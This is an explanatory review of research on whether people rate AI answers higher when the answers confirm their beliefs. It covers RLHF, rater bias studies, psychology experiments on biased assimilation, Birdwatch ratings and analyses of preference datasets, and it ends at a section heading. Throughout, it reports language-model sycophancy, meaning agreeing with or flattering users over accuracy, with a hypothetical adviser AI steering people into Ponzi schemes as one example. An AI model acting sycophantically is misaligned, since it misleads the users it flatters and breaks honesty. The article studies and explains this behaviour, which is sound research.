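# Evidence that people rate AI answers higher when the answers match their prior beliefs

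## What counts as a belief, an agreement and a rating

People who judge a chatbot's answers may favour the ones that agree with what they already believe. Companies train chatbots on such judgments, so if people reliably favour agreement, training will push a chatbot towards agreeing with users, even when they are wrong. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment "sycophancy".

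Sycophancy can also have sources other than ratings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tracked Claude 2, an assistant made by Anthropic, through the phase of its training that relies on ratings. The model was already sycophantic when that phase began, and they concluded that earlier phases probably also contribute. A chatbot's flattery therefore doesn't prove that people reward flattery, and evidence for that has to come from the ratings themselves.

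### How ratings train an assistant

The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the developers trained a language model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same message, which produced a preference dataset, a set of records showing which of two or more answers a person chose. The developers used this dataset to train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answer a contractor would choose. Finally, the assistant wrote new answers, the preference model scored them, and the developers adjusted the assistant to raise its scores. No person judged the answers in this last step, so the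 scores reflected whatever preferences the model had learned from the contractors.

The preference model gives each answer a number, and the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that a person will choose one answer over the other:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include people's reasons for choosing, so if raters favour answers they agree with, that preference affects the scores along with their preference for clear prose and correct sums.

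The raters also do little fact-checking. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a preference dataset that later researchers have analysed repeatedly. They told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only helpful and honest answers, but did not expect them to check facts much. The workers often preferred answers with broken web links.

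People suspected that such a system would encourage flattery before ChatGPT existed. In a 2021 essay, Ajeya Cotra imagined an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, judging the candidates only by how they behave in a trial. Some are "sycophants", who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. She argued that a model trained on human approval could turn out the same way, because evaluators sometimes approve of bad work that looks good. For example, a financial adviser model might steer customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns seem excellent. Cotra was concerned with approval in general and made no particular claim about raters' prior beliefs. Perez and colleagues (2022) came closer to the question of belief in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which found that larger language models more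 often repeat the answer that the user in a dialogue prefers. Both works proposed flawed human preferences as the cause. Sharma and colleagues tested that hypothesis, partly through a regression on existing preference data.

### Kinds of rating

"Rating" covers several tasks. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers choose the better of two answers at each turn of a conversation and continue from the one they chose. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Both methods produce relative judgments, which don't show whether any of the answers was good. A slight preference for agreement can decide the result when two answers are otherwise equal. Bai and colleagues let workers mark how strong their preference was, but they dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, regardless of strength.

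Single choices are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the researchers at Anthropic agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Analysts therefore check whether raters favor answers that agree with the user on average across thousands of pairs. A convenient measure is the win–loss margin, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agrees with the user more than the other answer does, minus the share in which it agrees less.

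A quality score applies to one answer by itself. Ouyang and colleagues also collected these, on a scale from 1 to 7. Experimenters may instead ask how far the person would rely on the source (a trust score) or whether the person would use the chatbot again (an intention to return). A thumbs-up is a click inside a chat product. It usually comes without a second answer for comparison, and users who do not click leave no rating.

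The same answer can rate high on one of these measures and low on another. A person may accept that a correction was accurate but not want to come back for another, or may enjoy a compliment without trusting the source more. A result about one kind of rating therefore may not hold for the others.

### Whose belief it is

A prior belief is what a person held about a matter before reading the answer. Users often state their beliefs outright, but a message can also imply one. For example, someone who asks how vaccines cause autism assumes that they do. Sharma and colleagues tried to score agreement with stated and implied beliefs separately, but they could not reliably distinguish the two statistically, so they reported a combined figure.

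The user is the person who wrote the message, and the rater is the person who judges the answers. A study can show very different things depending on whether they are the same person.

In the first case, the rater holds the belief. For example, someone who thinks that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis writes this to a chatbot, receives two answers and picks one. Among the large preference datasets, the closest to this case is Chatbot Arena, an open website where people put their own questions to two models and vote for the better answer. Even there, researchers can infer a visitor's belief only from the message, and a visitor may type a claim they know is false to see how the models respond.

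Raters can also play a user who holds the belief. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) puts HH-RLHF in this category, describing crowdworkers in a simulated user role who choose as if they had written the requests. Bai and colleagues, who collected the data, give a slightly different account, in which the workers did write the messages, on any topic that interested them. But the workers were paid to write, and may have said things they didn't believe to keep a conversation going. HH-RLHF probably mixes sincere messages with invented ones, and the choices alone are not enough to tell them apart.

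Often the belief is a user's, and the rater only sees that the user holds it. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors mostly judged answers to messages from OpenAI's customers. They had to infer what each customer wanted, and the paper warns that they could be wrong. Sharma and colleagues deliberately used a similar setup in an experiment with common misconceptions. They had crowdworkers judge the answers instead of the users who believed the misconceptions, and expected this to make the judgments more reliable. The crowdworkers could not look anything up.

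An onlooker may prefer the agreeing answer because they share the misconception, because the answer persuaded them, or because they think the user would like it. Only in the first case are they favouring their own prior belief. Sharma and colleagues asked workers only which answer was better, so their results can't separate these reasons. Choices made by onlookers and role-players still bear on how assistants turn out, since developers train on them. But a direct test of whether people favour answers that match their beliefs needs raters who hold those beliefs and, ideally, state them before rating the answers.

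### What the answer agrees with

A factual claim can be shown by evidence to be true or false. For example, "The Great Wall of China is visible from space" is false. An opinion rests on values or taste, such as the view that the death penalty is wrong. A judgment of personal conduct is about whether someone has behaved well or is about to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a tenant whose landlord ignored black mould for six months while the tenant's daughter developed breathing problems. The tenant now plans to open several accounts to destroy the landlord's online ratings, and thinks the landlord deserves it.

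Many claims fall between these types. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use seven labels, and classify "Turmeric cures arthritis" as unsupported (no solid evidence, but nobody has disproved it), "Remote work is more productive" as contested, and "My boss yelled at me today" as unverifiable. A chatbot cannot check whether the boss yelled, so it would be a mistake for it to dispute the claim.

Agreement means that the answer endorses the user's claim, view or self-assessment, whether or not that endorsement is justified. Bhattacharjee and colleagues grade it on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6), and they count what an answer leaves out. A reply to the vaccine question that calls the science "complex and still debated" never states that vaccines cause autism, but it leaves the user's assumption unchallenged and even supports it. Sympathy does not count as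 agreement. A good answer to the tenant can grant that the anger makes sense and still point out that posting from several accounts amounts to faking reviews. In any experiment where the agreeing answer is also the kinder one, the raters may be responding to the kindness.

### Why the user has to be wrong

The main difficulty is separating agreement from accuracy, because an answer that agrees with a true belief is also accurate. For example, Sharma and colleagues' list of 266 misconceptions includes "cracking your knuckles too much causes arthritis." One user may believe this and another may believe the opposite, and each may get an answer that agrees or disagrees with their belief.

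| | User's claim is true: "Knuckle-cracking does not cause arthritis" | User's claim is false: "Knuckle-cracking causes arthritis" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer agrees | Warranted agreement. The answer confirms that the habit does not cause arthritis. Accurate. | Inappropriate agreement. The answer confirms that the habit causes arthritis. Inaccurate. |
| Answer disagrees | Inappropriate pushback. The answer warns the user of arthritis anyway. Inaccurate. | Warranted correction. The answer explains that the habit does not cause arthritis. Accurate. |

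Raters who care only about accuracy will still choose agreeing answers more often if users are usually right. For example, such raters might pick the accurate answer 70% of the time and judge 100 pairs, each with one agreeing and one disagreeing answer. If the user is right in 80 pairs and wrong in 20, the agreeing answer wins 56 of the 80 and 6 of the 20. That makes 62 wins and 38 losses, a margin of +24 points, all of it because most of the users were right. A raw link between agreement and ratings is therefore weak evidence that raters prefer agreement, and it can differ between two datasets merely because users in one were right more often.

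When raters believe a false claim, the accurate answer is the one that disagrees with them. If they still prefer the answer that confirms the arthritis story, accuracy cannot be the reason. This is a severe test, because raters will prefer that answer only if agreement influences them more than accuracy does. Suppose agreement adds *a* points to an answer's margin and accuracy adds *c*. The agreeing answer then has a margin of *a* + *c* on true claims and *a* − *c* on false ones. If those margins are +50 and −30, *a* is 10 and *c* is 40, so these raters usually choose the correction, but agreement still has some influence on them. The calculation assumes that the two influences simply add up, which may not be true of real raters, but it shows why a study that finds people mostly preferring corrections has not ruled out an effect of agreement.

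The answers being compared must also be equally well written. Sharma and colleagues prepared two kinds of correction for the misconceptions in their study: a bare one along the lines of "I don't think that's right" and a full one that explains the error. Raters could prefer a fluent paragraph supporting the misconception to the bare correction simply because the correction gives no explanation. Researchers must also establish which claims are true before classifying them, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few of their 266 misconceptions may be true.

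Opinions do not fit the table because they can't be sorted into its true and false columns. If people prefer answers that share their view of the death penalty, researchers can rule out factual accuracy as the reason, but they also have no basis for calling the preference a mistake.

Even in a well-designed test on false claims, raters who believe a claim have a reason other than wanting to be flattered to prefer an answer that agrees with them. Someone who sincerely thinks that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis will consider the agreeing answer accurate, and so has a reason to give a lower rating to a source that denies it.

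## How people judge information that contradicts them

For decades before anyone rated a chatbot's answers, psychologists studied how people judge information that contradicts their beliefs. In a typical experiment, they find out what participants believe, show them evidence for or against it, and ask how good the evidence is. They usually write the evidence themselves so they can change its conclusion and keep everything else the same.

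### Ratings of evidence

The best-known experiment is *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so neither side had the better method overall. The students read criticisms of each study before rating how well it was conducted, on a scale from −8 to 8.

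Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment with 118 people online in 2014, using the same question wordings and lightly adapted materials. The average ratings from both experiments were:

| Who rated | Study finding that the death penalty deters | Study finding that it does not | Gap in favour of the agreeing study |
|---|---|---|---|
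| Supporters, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 | 3.1 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| Supporters, 2014 | 4.02 | 0.78 | 3.24 |
| Opponents, 2014 | −0.56 | 2.25 | 2.81 |

In both 1979 and 2014, supporters and opponents gave the higher rating to the study that agreed with them, and the gaps hardly changed over those 35 years. But the 1979 opponents rated even the study that agreed with them slightly below the midpoint, and the 2014 supporters rated the contrary study slightly above it. When participants rated how convincing the studies were, the gaps were again between 2.2 and 4.1 points.

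Lord, Ross and Lepper had picked students with strong views, but Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, also tested students who cared less. In two experiments, 126 and 136 students from introductory politics courses rated eight arguments about gun control or affirmative action, four on each side, from 0 to 100. The researchers took the arguments from the publications of campaigners such as the National Rifle Association and edited them to be similar in length and complexity. They repeatedly told the students to set their feelings aside and rate fairly. They also said the students would have to explain the controversy to other students, which gave them another reason to be even-handed.

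The students' ratings still followed their views. Taber and Lodge scored each student's view from 0 (most opposed) to 1 (most in favour), and scored the balance of the student's ratings (supporting arguments minus opposing ones) on another scale from 0 to 1. Moving from most opposed to most in favour shifted the balance by 0.33 to 0.47, depending on the issue and the experiment. Among the third of students with the weakest feelings, however, the shift was statistically indistinguishable from zero in three of the four comparisons. These subgroups had only about 20 people each, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest effect.

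Students who had strong views or knew a lot about politics spent 4 to 7 seconds longer on arguments they disagreed with. When students in the second experiment listed their thoughts, they wrote more about these arguments, and nearly all of it was critical. They seem to have accepted arguments they agreed with after little scrutiny and searched the others for faults. If people read chatbot answers this way, a rater who compares two equally flawed answers will more often notice the flaws in the one that contradicts their beliefs.

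Scientists show the effect too. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that advanced graduate students in the sciences rated the quality of research reports higher when the reports agreed with their beliefs, especially when they held those beliefs strongly. He then surveyed practising scientists on both sides of the dispute over telepathy. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and 38% and 30% of them replied, or about 74 and 39 people. Each received a report of an invented telepathy experiment, and he varied both the quality of its methods and whether it found any telepathy. Both groups rated the report higher when its result agreed with their beliefs. The effect was somewhat larger among the sceptics, but there were too few respondents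 to establish a small difference between the groups.

Expecting a particular result from a single study can have the same effect. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people what they thought a study would find before they read the report. Those who had expected the reported result thought better of the study's methods and considered its findings more important and interesting, though also more obvious.

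### How large the effect is

Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, combined 51 American experiments on political bias, with 18,815 participants. They included only experiments that gave people nearly identical information in two versions, one that suited their politics and one that did not, and asked them to judge the information itself. They left out Taber and Lodge's experiments because the arguments for the two sides differed too much in content. In 24 of the studies, the experimenters changed what the information said, as Lord, Ross and Lepper had done. In the other 27, they changed only where it came from. Cohen (2003), for example, showed people a welfare policy and told them either that most Democrats in Congress strongly supported it or that most Republicans did.

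The average correlation between how well information fit people's politics and how favourably they judged it was 0.245 (95% confidence interval 0.208 to 0.280), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ditto and colleagues describe this effect as small to medium. If the ratings of the agreeable and disagreeable versions follow bell curves of the same width, the correlation means that a random rating of the agreeable version would be higher than a random rating of the disagreeable one roughly 64% of the time, a win–loss margin of about 28 points. Without any bias, this would happen 50% of the time. People who compare two chatbot answers side by side could show a larger or smaller advantage, because they can see both versions and most of their questions have nothing to do with party politics.

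The effect also varied widely between experiments. Ditto and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new experiment of this kind could lie between 0.003 and 0.486, or from practically nothing to twice the average. They compared types of participants, topics and methods but found no feature that explained the differences. The two largest effects came from two of the most famous experiments, Cohen's (0.696, with 79 people) and Lord, Ross and Lepper's (0.643, with 48). Someone who had read only those two would expect an effect more than twice the average.

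Journals may also have preferred striking results. The 42 published studies averaged a correlation of 0.266. The nine unpublished ones averaged 0.139, which is still clearly above zero and corresponds to about 58% in the conversion above. However, a common statistical test for missing studies, which checks whether small studies report suspiciously large effects, showed no sign of a problem.

A chatbot doesn't usually belong to a political party, so the experiments that changed the content of the information are closer to a user reading its answers. Their average effect was 0.236, almost the same as the 0.251 for experiments that changed the source. People apparently rate information that contradicts them lower even when it isn't attributed to a rival.

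### Whether lower ratings are a mistake

Ditto and colleagues also found nearly equal bias among liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost (2019) rejected that comparison, arguing that researchers had chosen topics and materials in ways that avoided differences between left and right. Even if they are right, the comparison matters little here, because both groups favoured information that suited them.

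Their other, more relevant objection was that the bias in these experiments is not irrational, because people are entitled to judge new evidence in light of what they already know. If a study reported that smoking improves the lungs, most readers would rightly suspect an error.

Ditto (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, replied with an argument based on Bayes's theorem, the mathematical rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Applied to the odds that a belief is true, the rule is:

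odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In Bayes' theorem, prior beliefs set the odds before the evidence, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours a belief over its alternative. If people also use their prior beliefs to decide how strong the evidence is, they count those beliefs twice. Someone who judged evidence only by whether it fitted their beliefs could never learn that they were wrong, because they would dismiss every study that contradicted them. According to Ditto, a rational person has to judge a study by independent standards, such as the quality of its methods. The meta-analysis excluded experiments that measured only general opinions after people had read the evidence, because a rational reader's opinions should depend partly on what they believed before.

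Ditto also pointed to earlier experiments that had equated people's prior beliefs and still found bias, and to others in which emotional reactions accounted for part of the bias. In a survey described in the same reply, the researchers asked 401 online workers whether such results demonstrate bias, and reported that ordinary people agree with psychologists that they do. The survey is weaker support than the experiments because people can agree about what is rational and still be wrong.

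Either motivated reasoning or source inference can produce the rating gaps in these experiments. In motivated reasoning, people judge evidence in a way that protects a conclusion they want to hold. In source inference, they judge a source less reliable because it contradicts something they have reason to think true.

### Whether contrary information changes minds

In Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment, reading the same mixed evidence seemed to drive supporters and opponents of capital punishment further apart. After reading both studies, supporters reported that they had become more supportive, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points the other way.

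Some of their own figures don't fit this explanation well. When the students had seen only a card with a study's result, both groups reported moving towards that result, even when it contradicted their views. Opponents of capital punishment reported becoming slightly more favourable to it after reading that it deters murder. They reported moving against capital punishment only after reading about the study's methods and the criticisms of them, perhaps because the details gave them something to object to. However, the 2014 replication did not clearly reproduce the initial shift, since its participants hardly changed their views after seeing a contrary result.

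In the 1979 experiment, the researchers also asked students to estimate how much their own views had changed, which is difficult to do accurately. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four follow-up studies and found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues. They too found that people reported becoming more extreme about capital punishment. Other researchers measured opinions before and after people saw the evidence. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that did this found the groups moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people with moderate views sometimes become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often. They distinguished this from moving from a neutral position to a moderate one, which need not involve any resistance to evidence.

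Taber and Lodge measured students' views before and after they rated political arguments, which were more heated than those in most earlier work, and did find that some students became more extreme. These were students with strong views, those who knew most about politics, and those who had rated the arguments most unevenly. The most knowledgeable third became about 27% more extreme on affirmative action. But every student read arguments from both sides, and there was no comparison group that read no arguments, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from spending an hour thinking about politics.

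Factual corrections sometimes seemed to strengthen the false beliefs they were meant to remove, which became known as the backfire effect. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Nyhan and Reifler had students read mock news stories containing a misleading political claim, which some versions then corrected. Conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction were more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed such weapons before the 2003 invasion than conservatives who had not read it. The evidence on corrections was already mixed at the time. *The Failure Of Fact-Checking* (2014), a conference paper, lists three studies in which new information failed to correct people and three in which it succeeded, with one study appearing on both lists.

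Later researchers mostly failed to find a backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter looked for it on 52 issues, in five experiments with more than 10,000 participants. They deliberately included polarised topics, on which people would be expected to resist correction most, but none of their corrections backfired.

Guess and Coppock reached a similar conclusion in three large experiments, which included the comparison groups that earlier work on capital punishment lacked. They randomly assigned participants to receive different amounts of evidence for or against a position. Anything that happens to everyone during the session, such as thinking about the topic, affects all the groups alike, so any difference between them comes from the evidence.

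In one experiment, participants watched videos arguing for or against a higher minimum wage and then said what they thought the federal minimum should be. After the researchers adjusted for people's earlier answers and backgrounds, the opposing videos lowered Democrats' figure by $1.38, and the supporting videos raised Republicans' figure by 80 cents. Each group moved towards arguments that its party tends to reject. The Republican estimate is less certain because it was only 7 cents before the adjustment and there were only 226 Republicans.

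The experiment on capital punishment showed the same thing for a factual belief. Participants rated how certain they were that the death penalty reduces crime, on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, each report finding that the death penalty does not deter murder lowered conservatives' answers by 0.44 points, and each report finding that it does deter murder raised liberals' answers by 0.40 points. Both changes were modest but in the direction of the evidence.

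Guess and Coppock also looked for backlash among people with extreme views and people who considered the issue important. They found one possible case, among 355 people who cared little about gun control. These people leaned slightly further away from the evidence on one of the two measures, but the result was weak and disappeared after correcting for the number of comparisons. It was also unexpected, because backlash should be most likely among people who care most about the issue.

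### Accepting a correction without approving of it

The experiment on capital punishment measured both ratings and beliefs. People who read one report on each side rated the quality of the report that contradicted their view about 3 points lower. But when the researchers compared groups that had received different amounts of evidence, they found that contrary reports still shifted people's beliefs. Guess and Coppock point out that people can, in principle, learn from evidence they consider poor.

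A simple calculation shows how a reader can rate a study poorly because it contradicts her and still change her mind a little. Suppose she is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. She also thinks that half of all studies on the question are sound, meaning that they reach the true conclusion 90% of the time, and that the other half are worthless, meaning that they are equally likely to reach either conclusion. She now reads a study concluding that the death penalty does not deter murder. Under Bayes's theorem, she should lower the chance that this study is sound from 50% to about 26%, because a sound study would probably have agreed with her. But she should also lower her confidence in deterrence from 90% to about 79%, because the study might be sound. If the study had agreed with her, she should have raised the chance that it was sound to about 62%.

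Real readers don't do this arithmetic, and the experiment by Guess and Coppock doesn't show that the people who gave the harshest ratings also changed their minds, because it took the ratings from one group and measured the effect on beliefs by comparing groups. Still, the failure to find a backfire effect should give little reassurance to a company that trains a chatbot on ratings, because corrections can improve what users believe and also lower the scores the company collects. A low rating therefore doesn't prove that a correction failed.

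In the experiment, the contrary reports also changed what liberals and conservatives believed about deterrence more than they changed support for capital punishment. Someone may support or oppose executions for moral reasons that have nothing to do with murder rates. A chatbot that corrects such a person about deterrence might therefore change that belief but not their position on capital punishment, and they would still have the same reasons to dislike an answer that seems to take the other side.

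Participants in these experiments mostly rated a study or an argument rather than the source that delivered it. A reader who finds a study weak may think no less of the newspaper that reported it. Content and source are harder to judge separately with a chatbot, because the chatbot chooses the evidence, writes the correction and receives the rating.

### Ratings of fact-checking notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, provides ratings of corrections outside the laboratory. Volunteers write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Allen, Martel and Rand studied the system's pilot, called Birdwatch, in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022), when X was still Twitter.

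"Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other" (2022) examines Birdwatch, a Twitter program in which volunteers helped correct misinformation by writing notes on posts and rating each other's notes. Users were more likely to rate a note as unhelpful when its writer was on the other side of politics, and their partisanship predicted these ratings much better than the content of the notes did. They were also more likely to write negative notes about posts from political opponents. Their interest in fact-checking evidently did not keep politics out of their judgments.

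However, the study does not isolate the effect of agreement, because users chose which notes to rate instead of being assigned them at random. A note from a political opponent is also likely to criticise a post from the rater's own side, so the rater may dislike what it says, who wrote it, or both. Notes by opponents could also have been worse on average, although this would explain why each side marked down the other only if it were true for both sides. In the experiments that Ditto and colleagues combined, people's judgments shifted by similar amounts when researchers changed only the content or only the source, which suggests that both matter.

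The ratings also don't show whether the notes changed anyone's mind. A user who clicks "unhelpful" on a note about a politician they admire may still have stopped believing the politician's claim, or may never have believed it and just resent the criticism.

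## Which features of an answer predict that people choose it

The experiments on political bias and the ratings on Birdwatch concern how people judge studies, arguments and notes. Researchers can use preference datasets to find out whether people judge chatbot answers in the same way. But two answers usually differ in several ways at once, so the one that agrees with the user may also be longer, warmer or more accurate. In October 2023, Sharma and colleagues published an attempt to separate these influences using regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each feature is associated with an outcome when the others stay the same.

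### Turning choices into weights

The researchers drew 15,000 pairs of answers at random from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. They had Claude 2 suggest features to compare and merged those with similar meanings, which left 24 questions, such as which answer is more polite, concise or truthful. Two questions asked which answer agrees better with the user's preferences, biases and beliefs, one covering those the user stated and the other those the user implied. The paper counts 23 features, presumably because it treats these two as one.

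GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, answered every question for every pair with A, B or a tie. The researchers coded these answers as +1, −1 and 0, and then fitted this formula to the crowdworkers' choices:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α_Nφ_N)

- φᵢ is the label for feature *i*: +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if B has more, 0 if they tie.
- αᵢ is the weight of that feature, which the regression estimates. A positive weight means that people tend to choose answers with more of the feature.
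- N is the number of features.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the same curve that a preference model uses to turn a gap between two scores into a probability.

Suppose answer A is more polite and agrees more with the user, answer B is more concise, and they tie on everything else. The sum is then the weight for politeness plus the weight for agreement minus the weight for concision. If the sum is zero, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen.

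The regression is Bayesian, so the researchers started with an assumption about which weights were plausible and revised it using the data. They assumed that each weight came from a Laplace distribution centred at 0 with a scale of 0.01. This distribution is symmetric and peaks sharply at zero, so before seeing any choices they treated every feature as equally likely to help or hurt an answer, and unlikely to have much effect. A weight of 0.01 moves a 50% chance of being chosen by only a quarter of a percentage point. They chose this scale because it gave the best predictions on pairs they had set aside. The assumption makes it less likely that coincidences in the data will look like preferences, but it also pulls real effects towards zero, so the published effects may be somewhat too small.

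### Small effects that add up

The regression correctly predicted the crowdworker's choice in 71.3% of 1,000 held-out pairs. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, is right about 72% of the time. Sampling error alone could explain that gap in a test set this small. A regression on two dozen simple questions therefore predicts these choices about as well as a large neural network, although the network may rely on other features of the text.

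No single feature matters much. The strongest ones change the probability of a choice by up to about 6 percentage points, so that an answer with the feature beats an otherwise equal answer without it 56% of the time. In odds, this is:

odds at 50% = 0.50 / 0.50 = 1

odds at 56% = 0.56 / 0.44 ≈ 1.27

weight = ln(1.27) ≈ 0.24

The feature always multiplies the odds by 1.27, but the change in percentage points depends on the starting chance. If an answer already has an 80% chance of being chosen for other reasons, the feature raises its odds from 4 to about 5.1 and its chance to about 84%. If an answer in an otherwise even pair has three features of this strength, its odds are 1.27³, or about 2, and it wins about 67% of the time. A regression can therefore predict most choices by combining weak features.

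A win rate of 56% means that, among pairs that differ only in that feature, answers with the feature win 12 percentage points more often than they lose. The political experiments that Ditto and colleagues combined correspond to a margin of about 28 points, but they tested people on issues that divide the parties, whereas most conversations in HH-RLHF don't involve a belief that the crowdworker would want to defend.

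Matching the user's beliefs stayed among the most predictive features in two checks that Sharma and colleagues ran on the regression. In one, they refitted it six times, leaving out a different sixth of the pairs each time, to see how much the ranking depended on the particular data. In the other, they left out one feature at a time to see how much an unmeasured influence might distort the results for the rest. Authoritativeness ranked first in some of these runs. GPT-4 labeled answers authoritative if they were written in a confident or forceful style that may neglect nuance.

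Crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers, and an answer that agrees with a correct user is also accurate. The regression partly separates the two effects by including both truthfulness and agreement, so the weight for agreement describes pairs of answers that GPT-4 judged equally truthful. But GPT-4 sometimes misjudges what is true. If it rates two answers as equally truthful when the agreeing one is more accurate, and the crowdworker notices, the weight for agreement includes some of the effect of accuracy.

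The regression also has only one weight for agreement, whether the user is right or wrong, so it can't show whether raters react differently to agreement when they can see that the user is mistaken. An experiment in the same paper tests such cases directly, using 266 misconceptions.

### What the agreement label covers

GPT-4 answered two questions about agreement, which covered the user's preferences as well as beliefs. If a user says she is vegetarian and asks what to cook tonight, a recipe for lentil curry agrees better with her stated preferences than a recipe for steak, and a crowdworker who chooses the curry is rewarding an answer for doing what the user asked. A separate question about relevance probably accounts for some of this effect, but some of it may remain in the agreement feature. The result therefore shows that raters like answers that fit the user, which is broader than liking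 answers that confirm their own beliefs.

The agreement feature also combines stated and implied beliefs. An answer that agrees with one usually agrees with the other, so the regression could not separate their effects and would fit the choices almost equally well if weight shifted between them. Combining them was sensible, but Sharma and colleagues then ranked the combined feature against single ones, which may have contributed to its high rank.

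The researchers checked GPT-4's labels by hand and judged them good. They accepted that some were wrong but thought this mattered little in such a large dataset, and labels from Claude 2 gave similar results. A large dataset cancels out random errors but not a consistent bias. If GPT-4 tends to label the generally better answer as the one that agrees more with the user, agreement will look more important than it is, and Claude 2 could easily have the same bias.

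### Comfort, hedging and the user's assumptions

Many people bring chatbots personal problems in which there is no explicit claim to check. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, studied answers to such requests. They borrowed the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want to keep up in front of others, and defined social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, labelled each answer yes or no on three points:

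- Validation: the answer offers emotional support, for example by telling users that their feelings are valid.
- Indirectness: the answer makes suggestions ("You might want to try...") where it could tell the user what to do.
- Framing: the answer accepts the assumptions and goals in the user's question. Someone who asks how to cope with insecurity about dating a widower, for example, assumes that there is a reason to feel insecure.

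Three annotators labelled 150 examples for each feature, and GPT-4o matched their majority view on 83% to 88% of them. Only the framing label comes close to measuring agreement with a belief, since an answer can be sympathetic or tentative and still tell users that they are wrong.

The researchers then compared the answers that raters had preferred with those they had rejected. One comparison used 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets. Most came from PRISM, whose organisers encouraged participants to discuss contentious topics with chatbots. The rest came from LMSys and UltraFeedback, including about 99 from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the answers instead of people. The other comparison used 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, split equally between its parts on helpfulness and avoiding harm. The table gives the percentage of preferred and rejected answers with each label. Because each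 label is yes or no, the difference between the two percentages is also the win–loss margin.

| Pairs | Validation: preferred / rejected | Indirectness: preferred / rejected | Accepts framing: preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 38 / 33 (+5) | 58 / 54 (+4) | 18 / 19 (−1) |
| HH-RLHF, both parts | 5 / 4 (+1) | 47 / 41 (+6) | 55 / 55 (0) |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 4 / 4 (0) | 45 / 51 (−6) | 79 / 60 (+19) |
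| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 6 / 4 (+2) | 49 / 31 (+18) | 31 / 49 (−18) |

In the requests for advice, raters had a slight but statistically significant preference for comforting and tentative answers, but no preference for answers that accepted the user's framing. Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference datasets reward social sycophancy, but on these requests only the results on tone support this. The figures for accepting the user's framing are also strangely low, given that chatbots in the same paper accepted it in 88% of their answers to a different set of advice questions.

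The preference for a comforting tone may not extend to all other datasets either. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a study of the personality traits that raters reward, found that people preferred politer answers in the PRISM and MultiPref datasets, but apparently not in general data from Chatbot Arena. A comparison that draws mostly on PRISM may therefore overstate how much raters elsewhere care about tone.

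Accepting the user's framing has large, opposite effects on raters' preferences in the two parts of HH-RLHF, and these average to zero across the whole dataset. In the harmlessness part, raters preferred answers that challenged the user's framing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to refusals, since an answer that declines to help with something harmful also rejects the idea behind the request. In the helpfulness part, which Sharma and colleagues analysed, 79% of preferred answers accepted the user's framing, compared with 60% of rejected ones.

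That 19-point margin is consistent with the regression and larger than any effect in it, but this comparison does not hold the other features of the answers constant. GPT-4o was also instructed to count an answer as accepting the framing if it simply helped the user towards the stated goal. Raters who chose answers because they wanted help would produce the same margin, even if they did not want to hear that their assumptions were right.

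### Features found without a list

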